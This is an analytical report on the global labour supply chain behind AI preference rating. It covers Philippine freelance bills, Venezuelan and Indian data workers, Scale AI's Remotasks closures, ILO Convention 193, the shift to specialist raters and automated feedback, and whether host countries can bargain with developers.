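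At a budget hearing in September 2023, Representative Raoul Manuel asked what the labor department was doing about Remotasks. David Suarez, who was presenting the department's budget, said inspectors had probably not visited these employers because they were foreign, according to Rappler's *PH labor inspectors so far unable to monitor Filipinos* (2023). Suarez agreed that Congress needed to legislate. Rappler reports that the workers earned $6 to $10 a day, but the Post had given those figures as the minimum wage and reported that workers often earned far less.

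Suarez's explanation was incomplete, because Scale AI did have a local company to inspect. In 2019 it had incorporated Smart Ecosystem Philippines Inc., which employed several hundred salaried staff. The company also enlisted freelancers to work in at least seven places in the city of Cagayan de Oro, including a five-story building where some 900 people worked in shifts. In 2021 it spent more than $2 million on rent in the Philippines. Inspectors could have visited these sites, though they might then have had trouble proving that the freelancers were employees.

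The department also had limited capacity, with about 1,210 inspectors. In the first seven months of 2023, they checked 23,420 businesses for compliance with the minimum wage, or 22.9% of the country's small, medium and large enterprises.

### The freelance bills

Congress had considered protections for freelancers before the Remotasks investigation. The House approved House Bill 8817 by 195 votes to none, the Philippine News Agency reported. A later House passed a similar measure, House Bill 6718, according to NoypiGeeks. Neither became law, and because Philippine bills lapse at the end of each Congress, supporters have to start again.

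Their current version is House Bill 1988. Quismorio's *This landmark global pact marks perfect time to pass gig workers' protection* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two of the bill's authors, Migz and Luigi Villafuerte, were urging colleagues to prioritize it when the new session opened later that month. Another representative had filed a separate bill in April. Manila Bulletin's *Para sa millennials, Gen Z, Villafuertes push for freelance workers protection bill* (2026) ranks the Philippines third in the world as a market for freelance workers, after the United States and India. That ranking includes designers, programmers and many others whose work is unrelated to AI.

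A Senate proposal shows what such a law could do for raters. Senate Bill 1121, *An Act Providing Protection to Freelancers and for Other Purposes* (Gatchalian, 2025), explicitly names "crowdwork" and counts a foreign platform as a client. A foreign client's contracts would have to give the name and address of a representative in the Philippines. Once a worker showed that a task was complete, the client would have to prove it had paid. Freelancers could negotiate collectively with clients, and the labor department would seek agreements with the countries where platforms are registered.

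These provisions answer several of the complaints about Remotasks, but the bill has gaps. It defines a freelancer as someone "free from any forms of economic dependence, control or supervision by the client". A worker who earns a living from one platform's tasks, follows its detailed rules and has their work reviewed several times may not fit that definition. The platform could argue that the bill doesn't cover this worker, and the worker would then have to prove that they were an employee.

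The penalties are also weak for small tasks. The bill would require payment within 30 days unless the contract provides otherwise, and platforms write the contracts. Its fines apply to a client that makes a freelancer accept less than the agreed price, takes unauthorized deductions or makes workers waive their rights, but not to one that pays late. The maximum fine is three times the agreed price, so a platform that paid 30 cents for a $2 task could be fined at most $6. Fines for 10,000 proven cases of that size would total at most $60,000, for a company that investors then valued at about $7 billion.

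The bill's most ambitious provision bars terms below the minimum standards of the Labor Code. A court might read this as a wage floor for freelancers, which would matter much more than the fines. But the bill lists no specific penalty for violating this provision, and the court would first have to decide how a daily minimum wage applies to someone doing scattered tasks of a few minutes each.

### An outsourcing industry to protect

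Filipinos employed by an outsourcing company have a stronger legal position because their employer is local. Senate Bill 1493 would add protections on overtime pay, rest breaks, health insurance and the right to organize, according to People Matters. The industry's association and the labor department say they are working together on workers' welfare.

Their cooperation may help employees, but the outsourcing industry's size makes the government cautious. Many of the industry's jobs are in call centers and back offices, whose foreign clients could become nervous if the Philippines began a dispute with an American technology company. A threat to withhold raters would therefore put many jobs unrelated to rating at risk. The Philippines has more to lose from such a dispute than a country with as many raters but no outsourcing industry.

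Philippine companies also manage this kind of work in other countries. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, reports that Kenya's government celebrated a $10 million pledge, tied to 2,000 new jobs in Kenya, from ADEC Innovations, an outsourcing company headquartered in the Philippines. If such companies do more AI work abroad, Philippine owners and managers could profit while Filipino raters face more competition. The Philippine government would then have to choose which group to represent in any negotiation.

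### How Venezuela's collapse supplied workers

Falling oil prices, political instability and sanctions pushed Venezuela into a deep crisis in the second half of the 2010s, and around 2018 its currency became nearly worthless. By then carmakers were spending heavily on self-driving cars, which need enormous amounts of labeled video. Venezuela had many graduates with internet connections and computers, including laptops that the government had given to schoolchildren in better years. MIT Technology Review reports that by mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with the platforms Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up 75% of the workforce on each.

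Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues surveyed data workers in Venezuela, Argentina and Brazil for *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025). They offered the questionnaire as a paid task on the platform Microworkers, and also on Clickworker for Venezuela and Argentina. The Venezuelan and Argentine answers date from 2021 and 2022, and the Brazilian ones from 2023.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
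|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is the main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Earnings go mainly to necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |

The Venezuelans were the best educated of the three groups and earned the least, yet they depended most on the work. Nobody knows the full population of platform workers, so the sample may not be representative. But the differences between Venezuela and its neighbors are large, and all three groups answered nearly the same questions.

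Engineers accepted such pay because local wages were also low. Scale AI said that Remotasks workers in Venezuela earned a little more than 90 cents an hour on average. At that rate, a worker needed roughly 150 hours of tasks to match the average Venezuelan wage of about $138 a month. Few people could count on so many paid hours, and the survey's average of $70 a month is about half the local wage. Still, platforms paid in dollars, which held their value better than Venezuelan salaries.

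### Why a 75% share gave Venezuela no power

Venezuelans made up a larger share of the workforce on Hive Micro and Spare5 than any nationality did among OpenAI's early raters, but that share alone did not give Venezuela much leverage. Platforms closed programs and cut pay, and workers moved on to whatever work remained.

In 2019 Uber bought Spare5's owner and restricted access to the platform, and many Spare5 workers moved to Remotasks. In early 2020 Scale AI invited Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, a program that promised training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. Workers soon complained that the program undercounted their hours. A few months after the launch, it stopped paying for time beyond 60 hours a week. Scale AI cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the program that April, telling workers that it had been an experiment. Many said they never received their last payment,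 although Scale AI said its records showed no outstanding payments.

The high share may even have weakened the workers' position. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes a quota on Venezuelans' work, set partly to keep the workforce diverse and partly because clients considered Venezuelan work unsatisfactory. A buyer that wants workers from many countries will cap the share of any country that becomes dominant, which also limits how far that country's values could enter the data.

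Some workers got around such limits by using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to pose as residents of neighboring countries. Others bought established accounts on Appen, because new accounts received almost no tasks. Both practices make a vendor's records less reliable evidence of where its data came from. A developer that published a breakdown of its ratings by country could assign some of them to the wrong country without knowing it.

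Venezuelan workers traded advice in online groups, and one group of Appen workers shared links so that members could claim tasks the platform had shown to only one of them. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the 18-year-old founder of another group said its aim was to exchange help and information. These groups raised their members' earnings, but they did not bargain with the platforms over rates.

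The Venezuelan state was not bargaining either. Miceli and Posada argue in *The Data-Production Dispositif* that it was no coincidence that the Latin American platforms they studied had set up mainly in a country in deep crisis. Tubaro and colleagues describe a regulatory vacuum in which Venezuelan institutions could not protect workers, so the platforms set and enforced their own rules.

### Payments, sanctions and the changes of 2026

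Getting paid was complicated for Venezuelan workers. Appen held earnings until a worker had at least $10. Few places in Venezuela accepted payment from electronic wallets, so workers exchanged their dollars through brokers or the black market, where they risked high commissions and fraud. Scale AI at one point switched from PayPal to AirTM, a digital wallet that handled Venezuelan currency better, and workers reported that payments arrived weeks or months late. Tubaro and colleagues say that workers also used cryptocurrency to avoid the official exchange rate and the financial restrictions that followed international sanctions.

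The government had no easy way to count the workers, tax their income or see which companies were paying them, because so much of the money moved outside ordinary banks. It could have tried to block the digital wallets, but three quarters of the surveyed workers would have lost their main income, while the platforms could have recruited elsewhere.

US sanctions would also have made it hard for even a capable Venezuelan labor ministry to negotiate with an American vendor. Since 2019, they had barred American companies from most dealings with the Venezuelan government without US government permission. Scale AI could pay individual Venezuelans, but it could not freely sign an agreement with their government on wages or training.

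In January 2026 US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, and Vice President Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. The United States then began easing some sanctions, mainly on oil. That removes part of the political obstacle to dealing with the government, but it does not build a labor inspectorate or give Venezuela a claim on companies that operate from abroad. The surveys and investigations of Venezuelan data work predate the change, so they can't show how it has affected workers.

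If the economy recovers, individual workers could gain more than the state. An engineer who can get a decent job in the oil industry no longer has to label video for 90 cents an hour. But platforms came to Venezuela because its people were educated and desperate, and the platforms would have less reason to stay if wages rose.

Most of the documented Venezuelan work was image, video and lidar labeling (lidar uses lasers to map a car's surroundings). Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan engineer whom MIT Technology Review interviewed, used Google Translate to read many of the instructions. A worker who needs to do that would be poorly suited to comparing long answers in English, though well qualified to judge answers in Spanish. But many other countries have Spanish speakers, so the language alone gives Venezuela little bargaining power.

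### India's annotation industry and labor codes

NASSCOM, the association of India's software and outsourcing companies, estimated in 2021 that about 70,000 people in India did data annotation, generating roughly $250 million in annual revenue. It projected that the industry could reach $7 billion and a million workers by 2030. Annual revenue per worker would then nearly double, from about $3,600 to $7,000, so NASSCOM was assuming better-paid work as well as more of it. NASSCOM has an interest in optimistic forecasts, and it made this one before ChatGPT changed what AI developers buy. The figures also cover all kinds of annotation, so they are weak evidence about preference data.

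Indian law treats these workers differently depending on whether they are employees or gig workers. Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws* explains that the Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, gives gig and platform workers a national legal definition that places gig workers outside the traditional employer-employee relationship. They can benefit from registration and social security funds, but the Code on Wages applies to employees, so gig workers have no national minimum wage.

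In Hyderabad, an employee of an Indian outsourcing company who compares chatbot answers has a right to the minimum wage. Someone who does the same work at home as an independent contractor for an American platform has no such right, even if the platform checks every rating and can close their account at any time. Policy Circle notes that India has no satisfactory national test for when such control makes a contractor an employee. Contractors also lack a clear legal route to collective bargaining.

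Several states have gone further. Jharkhand requires minimum pay based on the time and distance a task involves, which suits delivery drivers better than raters. Karnataka, Telangana, Bihar and Jharkhand require platforms to disclose some information about the automated systems that monitor workers or influence decisions about them. The disclosure rules could be more useful to raters, who may lose access to work after failing test questions they didn't know were tests. But a state labor office would have to enforce them against a platform that might have no office in India.

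The gig sector provided work for about 12 million people in India in the 2025 financial year, according to the official estimate. With so many workers involved and regular jobs scarce, the government is cautious and wants room to regulate the sector. A rule for ride-hailing and delivery companies could affect many more people than one for raters, so raters are unlikely to be lawmakers' main concern.

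Some Indian vendors offer better terms than the law requires. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite Karya, a small platform that promises fair wages to people in rural India, as an ethical alternative to ordinary data labeling. Karya collects speech and text in Indian languages, and its rural workers have knowledge that cheaper workers abroad may lack. Its model is harder to apply to English ratings, where a vendor that pays more must compete with vendors in many countries.

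### Languages and users

India's constitution lists 22 languages. A developer that wants people to judge medical answers in Odia or Assamese has to recruit mainly in India, however many English-speaking raters are available in Nairobi or Manila. India's bargaining advantage is smaller for languages also spoken in neighboring countries. Bangladesh has more Bengali speakers than India, Pakistan has more Punjabi speakers, and Sri Lanka has many Tamil speakers. Indians living abroad could also do some of the work, though usually at higher pay.

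Knowledge of a language is valuable to a developer only if the developer wants to serve its speakers. This gives India an advantage over Kenya and Venezuela, because its hundreds of millions of internet users make even a regional language a large market. Developers also have a reason to ask Indian users what they want. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Indians chose Llama's default answer much less often than Americans did, so answers tuned to American ratings may not please them.

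India's market also gives it access to the heads of the leading AI developers. In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting in New Delhi, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic came. They would have had good commercial reasons to come even if none of their raters had been Indian. A government that controls access to a large market can make demands of any company that sells there, even one that has never hired data workers there.

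Indian model developers could strengthen the government's position further. Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, builds models for Indian languages with support from a government program. If a foreign company refused India's terms, users could turn to domestic models. Domestic developers also give Indian raters more potential employers. But these companies need affordable ratings too, so they might oppose a rule that raised raters' pay.

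### A treaty on platform work

A shared standard could help countries that fear losing work to each other. On June 12, 2026, the conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, adopted Convention 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labor standards for gig work. The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) defines platforms to include those where work is done entirely online, so it can cover raters as well as drivers.

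Several of its rules address problems that Remotasks workers described. Workers could ask for a written explanation of an automated decision and, if it withheld their pay or closed their account, for a review with appropriate human involvement. Countries would have to make sure that platforms pay what they owe on time and in full. But the minimum wage guarantee covers only workers in an employment relationship, and countries need only consider extending it to others.

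Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, by an adviser to an Indian federation of app-based transport workers, presents Article 19 as a loss for workers. Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern a worker's terms, taking the contract into account. A platform could use that wording to argue for the law of California. However, Article 19 makes an exception for national laws that provide otherwise, so a host state could apparently require that its own law apply.

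The convention puts duties on platforms and intermediaries through national law, but no separate duties on the client that requests the work. Scale AI would therefore be responsible for a Remotasks worker's pay, while a developer that bought the finished data would not, unless a country went further than the convention. As in Kenya, workers could be left with a claim against the company between them and the developer.

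According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026), the convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The Villafuertes cited it in support of their bill. India's employer and worker representatives voted for the convention, but its government abstained. India's choice matters to the Philippines because both countries offer many English-speaking workers. If only the Philippines adopted strict rules, a platform could send more tasks to India, but if both did, it would have to find workers in other countries.

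### Comparing the three countries

The table applies the four conditions for leverage. The entries are judgments from the evidence above, not measurements.

| Condition | Philippines | Venezuela | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work | Substantial in some early preference data projects; current share unknown | Very high on two platforms in 2018, mostly for images and video | Large annotation industry; dominant in some Indian languages |
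| Time to replace it | Probably short for English tasks | Short | Probably short for English, longer for some Indian languages |
| Cost of a stoppage at home | High, because it could frighten other outsourcing clients | Severe for workers who depend on platforms | Serious for workers, small for the economy |
| Legal reach | Good over local companies, weak over foreign platforms | Very weak | Good over local employers; market access gives some reach over foreign developers |
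| **Leverage from rating work** | **Limited** | **Almost none** | **Limited in English, moderate in some Indian languages** |

India has the strongest overall position, but most of its strength comes from developers wanting Indian customers and would remain if they stopped hiring Indian raters. The Philippines has a longer record in English-language rating work but would have less to bargain with if that work left. It could extend its legal reach by passing a freelance law and enforcing it against companies with local affiliates, although neither step would make Filipino raters harder to replace.

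India could use its market to help raters, for example by requiring every developer that sells there to disclose what its Indian raters earn. Its labor codes don't link market access to the treatment of raters, and the government's abstention on the ILO convention suggests that it puts more value on freedom to regulate platforms in its own way. It could also bargain for data centers, cheaper subscriptions or better models in Indian languages. Indian users and companies might gain a great deal from that without any change in raters' pay.

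## How easily developers can replace a country's raters

A government that threatens to withhold or regulate rating work can win better terms only if the developer would struggle to get the ratings some other way. Since 2023, vendors and developers have closed a platform in entire countries, hired lawyers and physicists for work that once went to generalists, and automated many judgments.

### Remotasks leaves Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan

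Remotasks, Scale AI's labeling platform, closed in all three countries in March 2024. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024), a collection of interviews by a former Remotasks worker, reports that workers in Kenya were already unable to withdraw their Remotasks earnings in December 2023, when the payment service AirTM told them it was investigating the money. AirTM later froze their accounts, citing claims that they had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks.

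The company then emailed its Kenyan users that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024". The email, quoted in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024), promised payment for finished work but gave no reason for the closure. Workers had a few days' notice at best. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) reported that some received emails the week before they lost access. Many others found out only when they tried to log in, according to Gold's summary of an investigation by the news site Rest of World.

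Scale AI has since given several explanations. A spokesperson told Rest of World that the closures were for "enhanced security protocols" and blamed an administrative error for the lack of communication. In 2025 the company told the news agency AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya and closed accounts that broke its internal rules (Rojas, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*). It also said it had paid for all completed tasks, which workers dispute. It told CBS News only that it had paid for work done "in line with our community guidelines". CBS noted that the shutdown came as workers were starting to complain in public.

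Some of these explanations could be true together, since account sharing is a security problem and also breaks the rules. But individual misconduct doesn't explain why the company shut out everyone in three countries.

Where the work went is not public. Remotasks had also blocked new sign-ups in Thailand, India, Poland and Vietnam, so it was not openly recruiting replacements there. It may have sent the tasks to existing workers in other countries, ended the projects, or moved some of them to Outlier. Scale AI had created Outlier, a platform for expert contributors, after demand for language model data surged in 2023 (Zhu, 2024, *A New Era of Outlier*).

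Some of the work may even have stayed in Kenya. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group, run from a Kenyan phone number, that offered verified Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Such accounts would also weaken a stoppage called by a government, because workers who needed the money could keep working under someone else's name.

The closures show that a platform can leave three countries within days. They are weaker evidence that it could replace the workers, because Scale AI may have needed less of their work. Much of that work was image and lidar labeling, although Musau's report also mentions copywriting and AI model training. There is also no sign that a government had made demands, so the closures don't show how the company would have responded to them.

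### Specialists in place of generalists

Ratings by generalists produced chatbots that sounded clever but were unreliable at real work. By 2025 this had raised fears that progress would stall, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article about people who train AI. Developers responded by paying professionals to show models what good work in their field looks like.

Mercor grew quickly by meeting this demand. It began in 2023 by using AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies, then switched to training data when AI developers kept asking for experts. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models improve, a claim that would also appeal to Mercor's investors.

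Data Phoenix's *Mercor raises $350M at $10B valuation* reports that in late 2025 Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of $85 an hour. That is about 35 minutes of paid work per contractor per day, so few of them can have been working full time at that rate.

Pay rates vary widely with the work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting on the highest rates. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* is a Mercor listing from December 2026.

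| Work | Hourly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | October 2026 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | October 2026 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | October 2026 |
| Geophysicist, on Mercor | $80–$90 | December 2026 |
| Expert in biology or the Malay language, on Outlier | $30–$50 | 2025 |
| Anthropic's minimum for data labelers | $16 | 2025 |

Anthropic, which buys data from Surge AI, gave AFP the $16 figure. That is eight times the highest take-home pay of OpenAI's safety labelers in Nairobi in 2021 and 2022. A developer that accepts such a minimum can afford to raise pay in Kenya or to hire in another country.

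The shift to specialists has probably moved some of the work to richer countries. Rojas reports that most labelers live in low-wage countries but that the industry is growing in America and Europe. PYMNTS notes that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. An Oxford Economics estimate published by Scale AI put the American industry's contribution to GDP at $5.7 billion in 2024. The Financial Times described a move from cheap labor in Africa and Asia to highly paid experts, according to a summary in GenZ News' *Companies like Scale AI are replacing low-cost data labelers*.

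Some specialists can come from outside the United States. A civil rights attorney has to know American law, but the geophysics job was open to applicants in most countries, and a Kenyan or Indian geophysicist could do it. These specialists are harder to replace than people who compare everyday chatbot answers. But a project needs few of them, and they can usually find other work, so their skills give them more bargaining power than they give their governments.

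Generalist raters in rich countries have proved replaceable too. Business Insider reported that xAI laid off about 500 generalist "AI tutors" in September 2025 while planning to hire many more specialists. That same month, GlobalLogic fired almost 250 people working on Google's Gemini, after several had complained about pay and conditions. Silva describes an earlier case at Appen, where American raters working for Google won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour with a union's support. A year later, Google ended the contract and said it would move the work to new suppliers. Google cited efficiency, and it's impossible to tell from the timing alone whether the raise mattered.

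Vendors have little power to resist developers. Silva found that a single technology company sometimes provides between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the large developers each use several vendors. Google reportedly provided about $150 million of Scale AI's revenue, a fifth of the total, when it left in 2025 over Scale AI's deal with Meta. A month after the deal, Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Mercor lost Meta as a client after a data breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). A vendor that accepted a host state's terms and tried to pass the cost on to developers would risk losing them as clients.

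The workers bear most of this risk. One Mercor contractor, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, spent two days writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria before the company paused and then cancelled the project. Her next job was to grade real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. The developer could learn how its chatbot served them without hiring raters in either country.

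### Machine judgments

AI feedback replaces the rater with a model. Anthropic published the best-known version in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. For preference data, the method works like this:

1. The developer writes a set of principles, such as "choose the answer that is less likely to help someone commit a crime".
2. The model being trained answers a prompt twice.
3. A judge model receives the prompt, the two answers and one of the principles, and predicts whether A or B fits the principle better.
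4. The software stores the judge's probabilities as the label. If the judge gives A 80% and B 20%, the Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.
5. The developer fits a reward model to these labels and continues with reinforcement learning as usual.

Anthropic first had the model criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained it to imitate the rewritten versions. It kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used the AI judge's comparisons for harmlessness. Raters in different countries have been found to disagree about offensiveness and harm, among other subjects, so Anthropic used AI for some of the judgments in which raters' location might have mattered most.

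Past raters and pre-training still influence the judge model, but this gives a host state no leverage, because the state can't take back judgments its workers have already sold.

Automatically checked rewards don't require comparisons from raters in any country. The developer gives the model a task with a test, such as writing a program that must produce a certain output, and the model makes several attempts. A computer runs each attempt and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. A common training method subtracts this average from each reward, which gives the successful attempts a score of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

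This works well for software and mathematics, but no computer test can establish that a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. 凤凰网 reports that developers have therefore spent billions of dollars on criteria written by professionals. For example, a lawyer might list ten points that a memo on an eviction should cover. A judge model checks each point, and a memo that covers seven gets a reward of 0.7. Writing the list may take hours, but the developer can use it to grade thousands of memos. The list gives the lawyer's standards far more influence on the model than a single comparison would, yet the developer no longer needs the lawyer once the list is finished.

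Developers don't disclose how much their latest models rely on human and machine judgments, so the clearest evidence of what people still do comes from vendors and workers. In 2026, Mercor's contractors were writing prompts, model answers and criteria, checking each other's work, and judging tone in real conversations. Silva adds that workers increasingly test chatbots after release for false or harmful answers. Anthropic was still setting pay rates for human labelers three years after it published constitutional AI. People evidently remain useful for setting standards, judging matters of taste and finding failures. Large volumes of routine comparisons are easier to automate, and a host state would most naturally threaten to withhold this work.

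### What a stoppage costs each side: an invented example

Suppose a country supplies a developer with 20,000 English comparisons a month at $2 each, and raters elsewhere can do the same job for $2.60. If the country stops the work, it loses $40,000 a month in contract revenue. The developer pays an extra $12,000 a month, plus the cost of any delay while its vendor finds and trains new raters. That delay would have to cost $28,000 in the first month for the developer to lose as much as the country.

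The country has some bargaining power. A 10% price increase would cost the developer $4,000 a month, which is cheaper than replacing the raters, so the developer might agree. Above $2.60 a comparison, replacing them would be cheaper. The developer might leave before the price reaches that level if it expects another demand next year or fears that other countries will make similar demands.

The $40,000 is a rough measure of the country's loss. The loss is smaller if the raters quickly find other clients, and larger in the long run if the developer never comes back.

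Now suppose that the comparisons are in a language spoken only in that country, so the developer can't buy them anywhere else. Without them, it has to postpone a product that would earn $100,000 a month after the cost of the ratings. A stoppage then costs the developer $100,000 a month, and the country still loses $40,000. The developer would be better off paying up to $5 more per comparison than going without.

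| Task | Developer's monthly loss | Country's monthly loss | Most the developer should pay per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $12,000, plus delay | $40,000 | $2.60, plus something to avoid delay |
| Local language, product earns $100,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $7.00 |
| Local language, product earns $10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $2.50 |

The last row shows that being the only supplier doesn't guarantee leverage. If few speakers of the language would pay for the product, the developer loses little revenue by dropping the language, and the country has slightly less leverage than it had with English. These figures also assume that the developer needs human ratings. If a judge model could do the work acceptably for a few cents per comparison, the country would have almost no leverage in any row.

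### Why rating work makes a poor chokepoint

Some countries gain great power from their position in a global network. In their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that many economic networks concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, the Belgian company SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. The banks had no good alternative, because nearly every bank they wanted to deal with used SWIFT.

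A hub of that kind gets stronger as more people join. Banks use SWIFT because other banks do, but a developer gains little from hiring raters in the same country as its rivals. It may even prefer to keep away from those rivals. Google reportedly left Scale AI to stop Meta from learning about Google's plans and data.

A developer that loses its raters still has all its old comparisons and the models trained on them, whereas a bank's payments stop the day it loses access to a payment network. The old comparisons do become less useful with each new model.

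Most host states lack the required control as well. In Farrell and Newman's theory, a state needs both legal authority over the hub and institutions that can use it. Venezuela had neither, even when its people dominated the workforce on two foreign platforms. If the industry has hubs, they are the vendors and developers, most of which are American. The theory therefore suggests that Washington could cut off a country's raters more easily than that country could cut off a developer.

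### Local knowledge and joint action

Languages are the best reason to doubt this pessimism, and India's advantage in some of its regional languages is the clearest case. Outlier's listing for Malay speakers offered the same pay range as its listings for biologists, so a language can be a well-paid specialty. But developers could also hire Malay speakers from Singapore and Brunei.

Red-teaming can require local knowledge even when it's in English. Someone who follows Kenyan politics is more likely than other English speakers to know which nickname for an ethnic group is an insult, or which false story about polling stations is going around before an election. A developer may need only a few dozen such testers, so a stoppage would cost the country little revenue and could leave the developer with a failure that it finds only after release. But a government would have a reason not to threaten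 a stoppage, because the model's failures would mostly hurt the country's own citizens.

Host states could also greatly increase their bargaining power by acting together, even without raters who speak a rare language. In the example, replacements cost $2.60 because another country offers the work at that price. If every country with cheap English-speaking raters demanded the same terms, and the next alternative cost $5, a stoppage would cost the developer $60,000 a month, more than the first country's $40,000.

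Such an agreement would be hard to maintain because each government could attract work by staying out or enforcing the terms weakly. Kings Korodi, who helped found a group for data and platform workers in Nairobi, told Arends that officials there already neglect labor protection because they want outsourcing investment. Even a firm agreement would limit prices only among its members, and developers could still turn to American raters or judge models.

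### Labor standards, supply-chain law and an outsourcing tax

The platform work convention that the ILO adopted in June 2026 could give host states a common minimum standard without a separate deal. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that the convention is strong because it also covers self-employed workers. They would have the right to bargain collectively, and to withdraw from work that they reasonably believe puts their health in serious and imminent danger. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, interprets the right to withdraw as protecting online workers who refuse continued exposure to harmful content.

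De Stefano also argues that Articles 19 and 21 together rule out a clause that would send someone with a small claim to a distant court, because Article 21 promises workers easy access to remedies. This is De Stefano's answer to platforms that might use the wording of Article 19 to argue for foreign law. Judges may not accept this reading, but governments can settle the matter by writing it into national law.

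The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it could not bind anyone before June 2027. A ratifying state must apply it to platforms operating in its territory and people working there. The state may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where it finds special and substantial problems, if it consults employers and workers and gives its reasons. A government that wants data work could try to use this exception for platforms that hire raters. The United States, home to most of the vendors, voted against the convention (Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*).

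The convention might not have prevented the Remotasks closures. It forbids closing accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, and De Stefano thinks this covers arbitrary closures. But a worker's right to a written explanation applies to decisions by automated systems, and managers may have decided to leave Kenya. The convention does not require a platform to stay in a country. Its rule on timely and full payment would have been more useful to workers whose money had disappeared.

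European supply-chain law works differently because it applies to the buyer. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and address them. A developer covered by it would have the same duty if its vendor moved the work from Kenya to India. The directive could also weaken the common defense that the vendor is responsible for working conditions as the raters' employer, which Google used when GlobalLogic fired its Gemini raters.

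Leila Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament, told AFP that the EU's supply-chain directive might help data workers, who are not mentioned in the EU's AI regulation or its directive on platform work. But member states were already questioning the supply-chain directive in 2025, and the EU has since weakened it. Silva expects it to still cover the largest technology companies. Its effect on raters will depend on whether regulators trace the supply chain beyond the first vendor to the people doing the tasks, whom even the developer may be unable to identify.

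In September 2025 Senator Bernie Moreno introduced the HIRE Act, which would impose a 25% tax on American companies' payments to foreign workers and firms for services that benefit American consumers. The tax would weaken host states' bargaining position. In the example, it would raise the first country's price from $2 to $2.50 and the foreign replacement's from $2.60 to $3.25. If American raters charged $3, they would become the cheapest replacement, and a stoppage would cost the developer $10,000 a month instead of $12,000. The tax revenue would go to the US Treasury, not to the raters or their governments.

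### Organizing across borders

Workers have begun to organize across borders without waiting for their governments. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports the launch of Data Workers United, which brings together data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States. The Distributed AI Research Institute and the Berlin group Superrr support it, with money from a philanthropy in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. More than 100 people attended its first online meeting in late November 2026. Over the next two years it plans to offer training, connect workers and support labor disputes, and it is considering a world congress in fall 2027.

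Such a network could help workers who know little about each other's treatment, like the Venezuelans and Filipinos on Remotasks. Members who compare rates and account closures would know sooner when a vendor is moving work, and could ask colleagues in the country receiving it not to accept lower pay. But nondisclosure agreements make these conversations risky, and very few people attended the meeting compared with the roughly 30,000 who work through Mercor alone. The group hasn't negotiated with a vendor or called a strike, so its effect on the cost of replacing raters is still untested.
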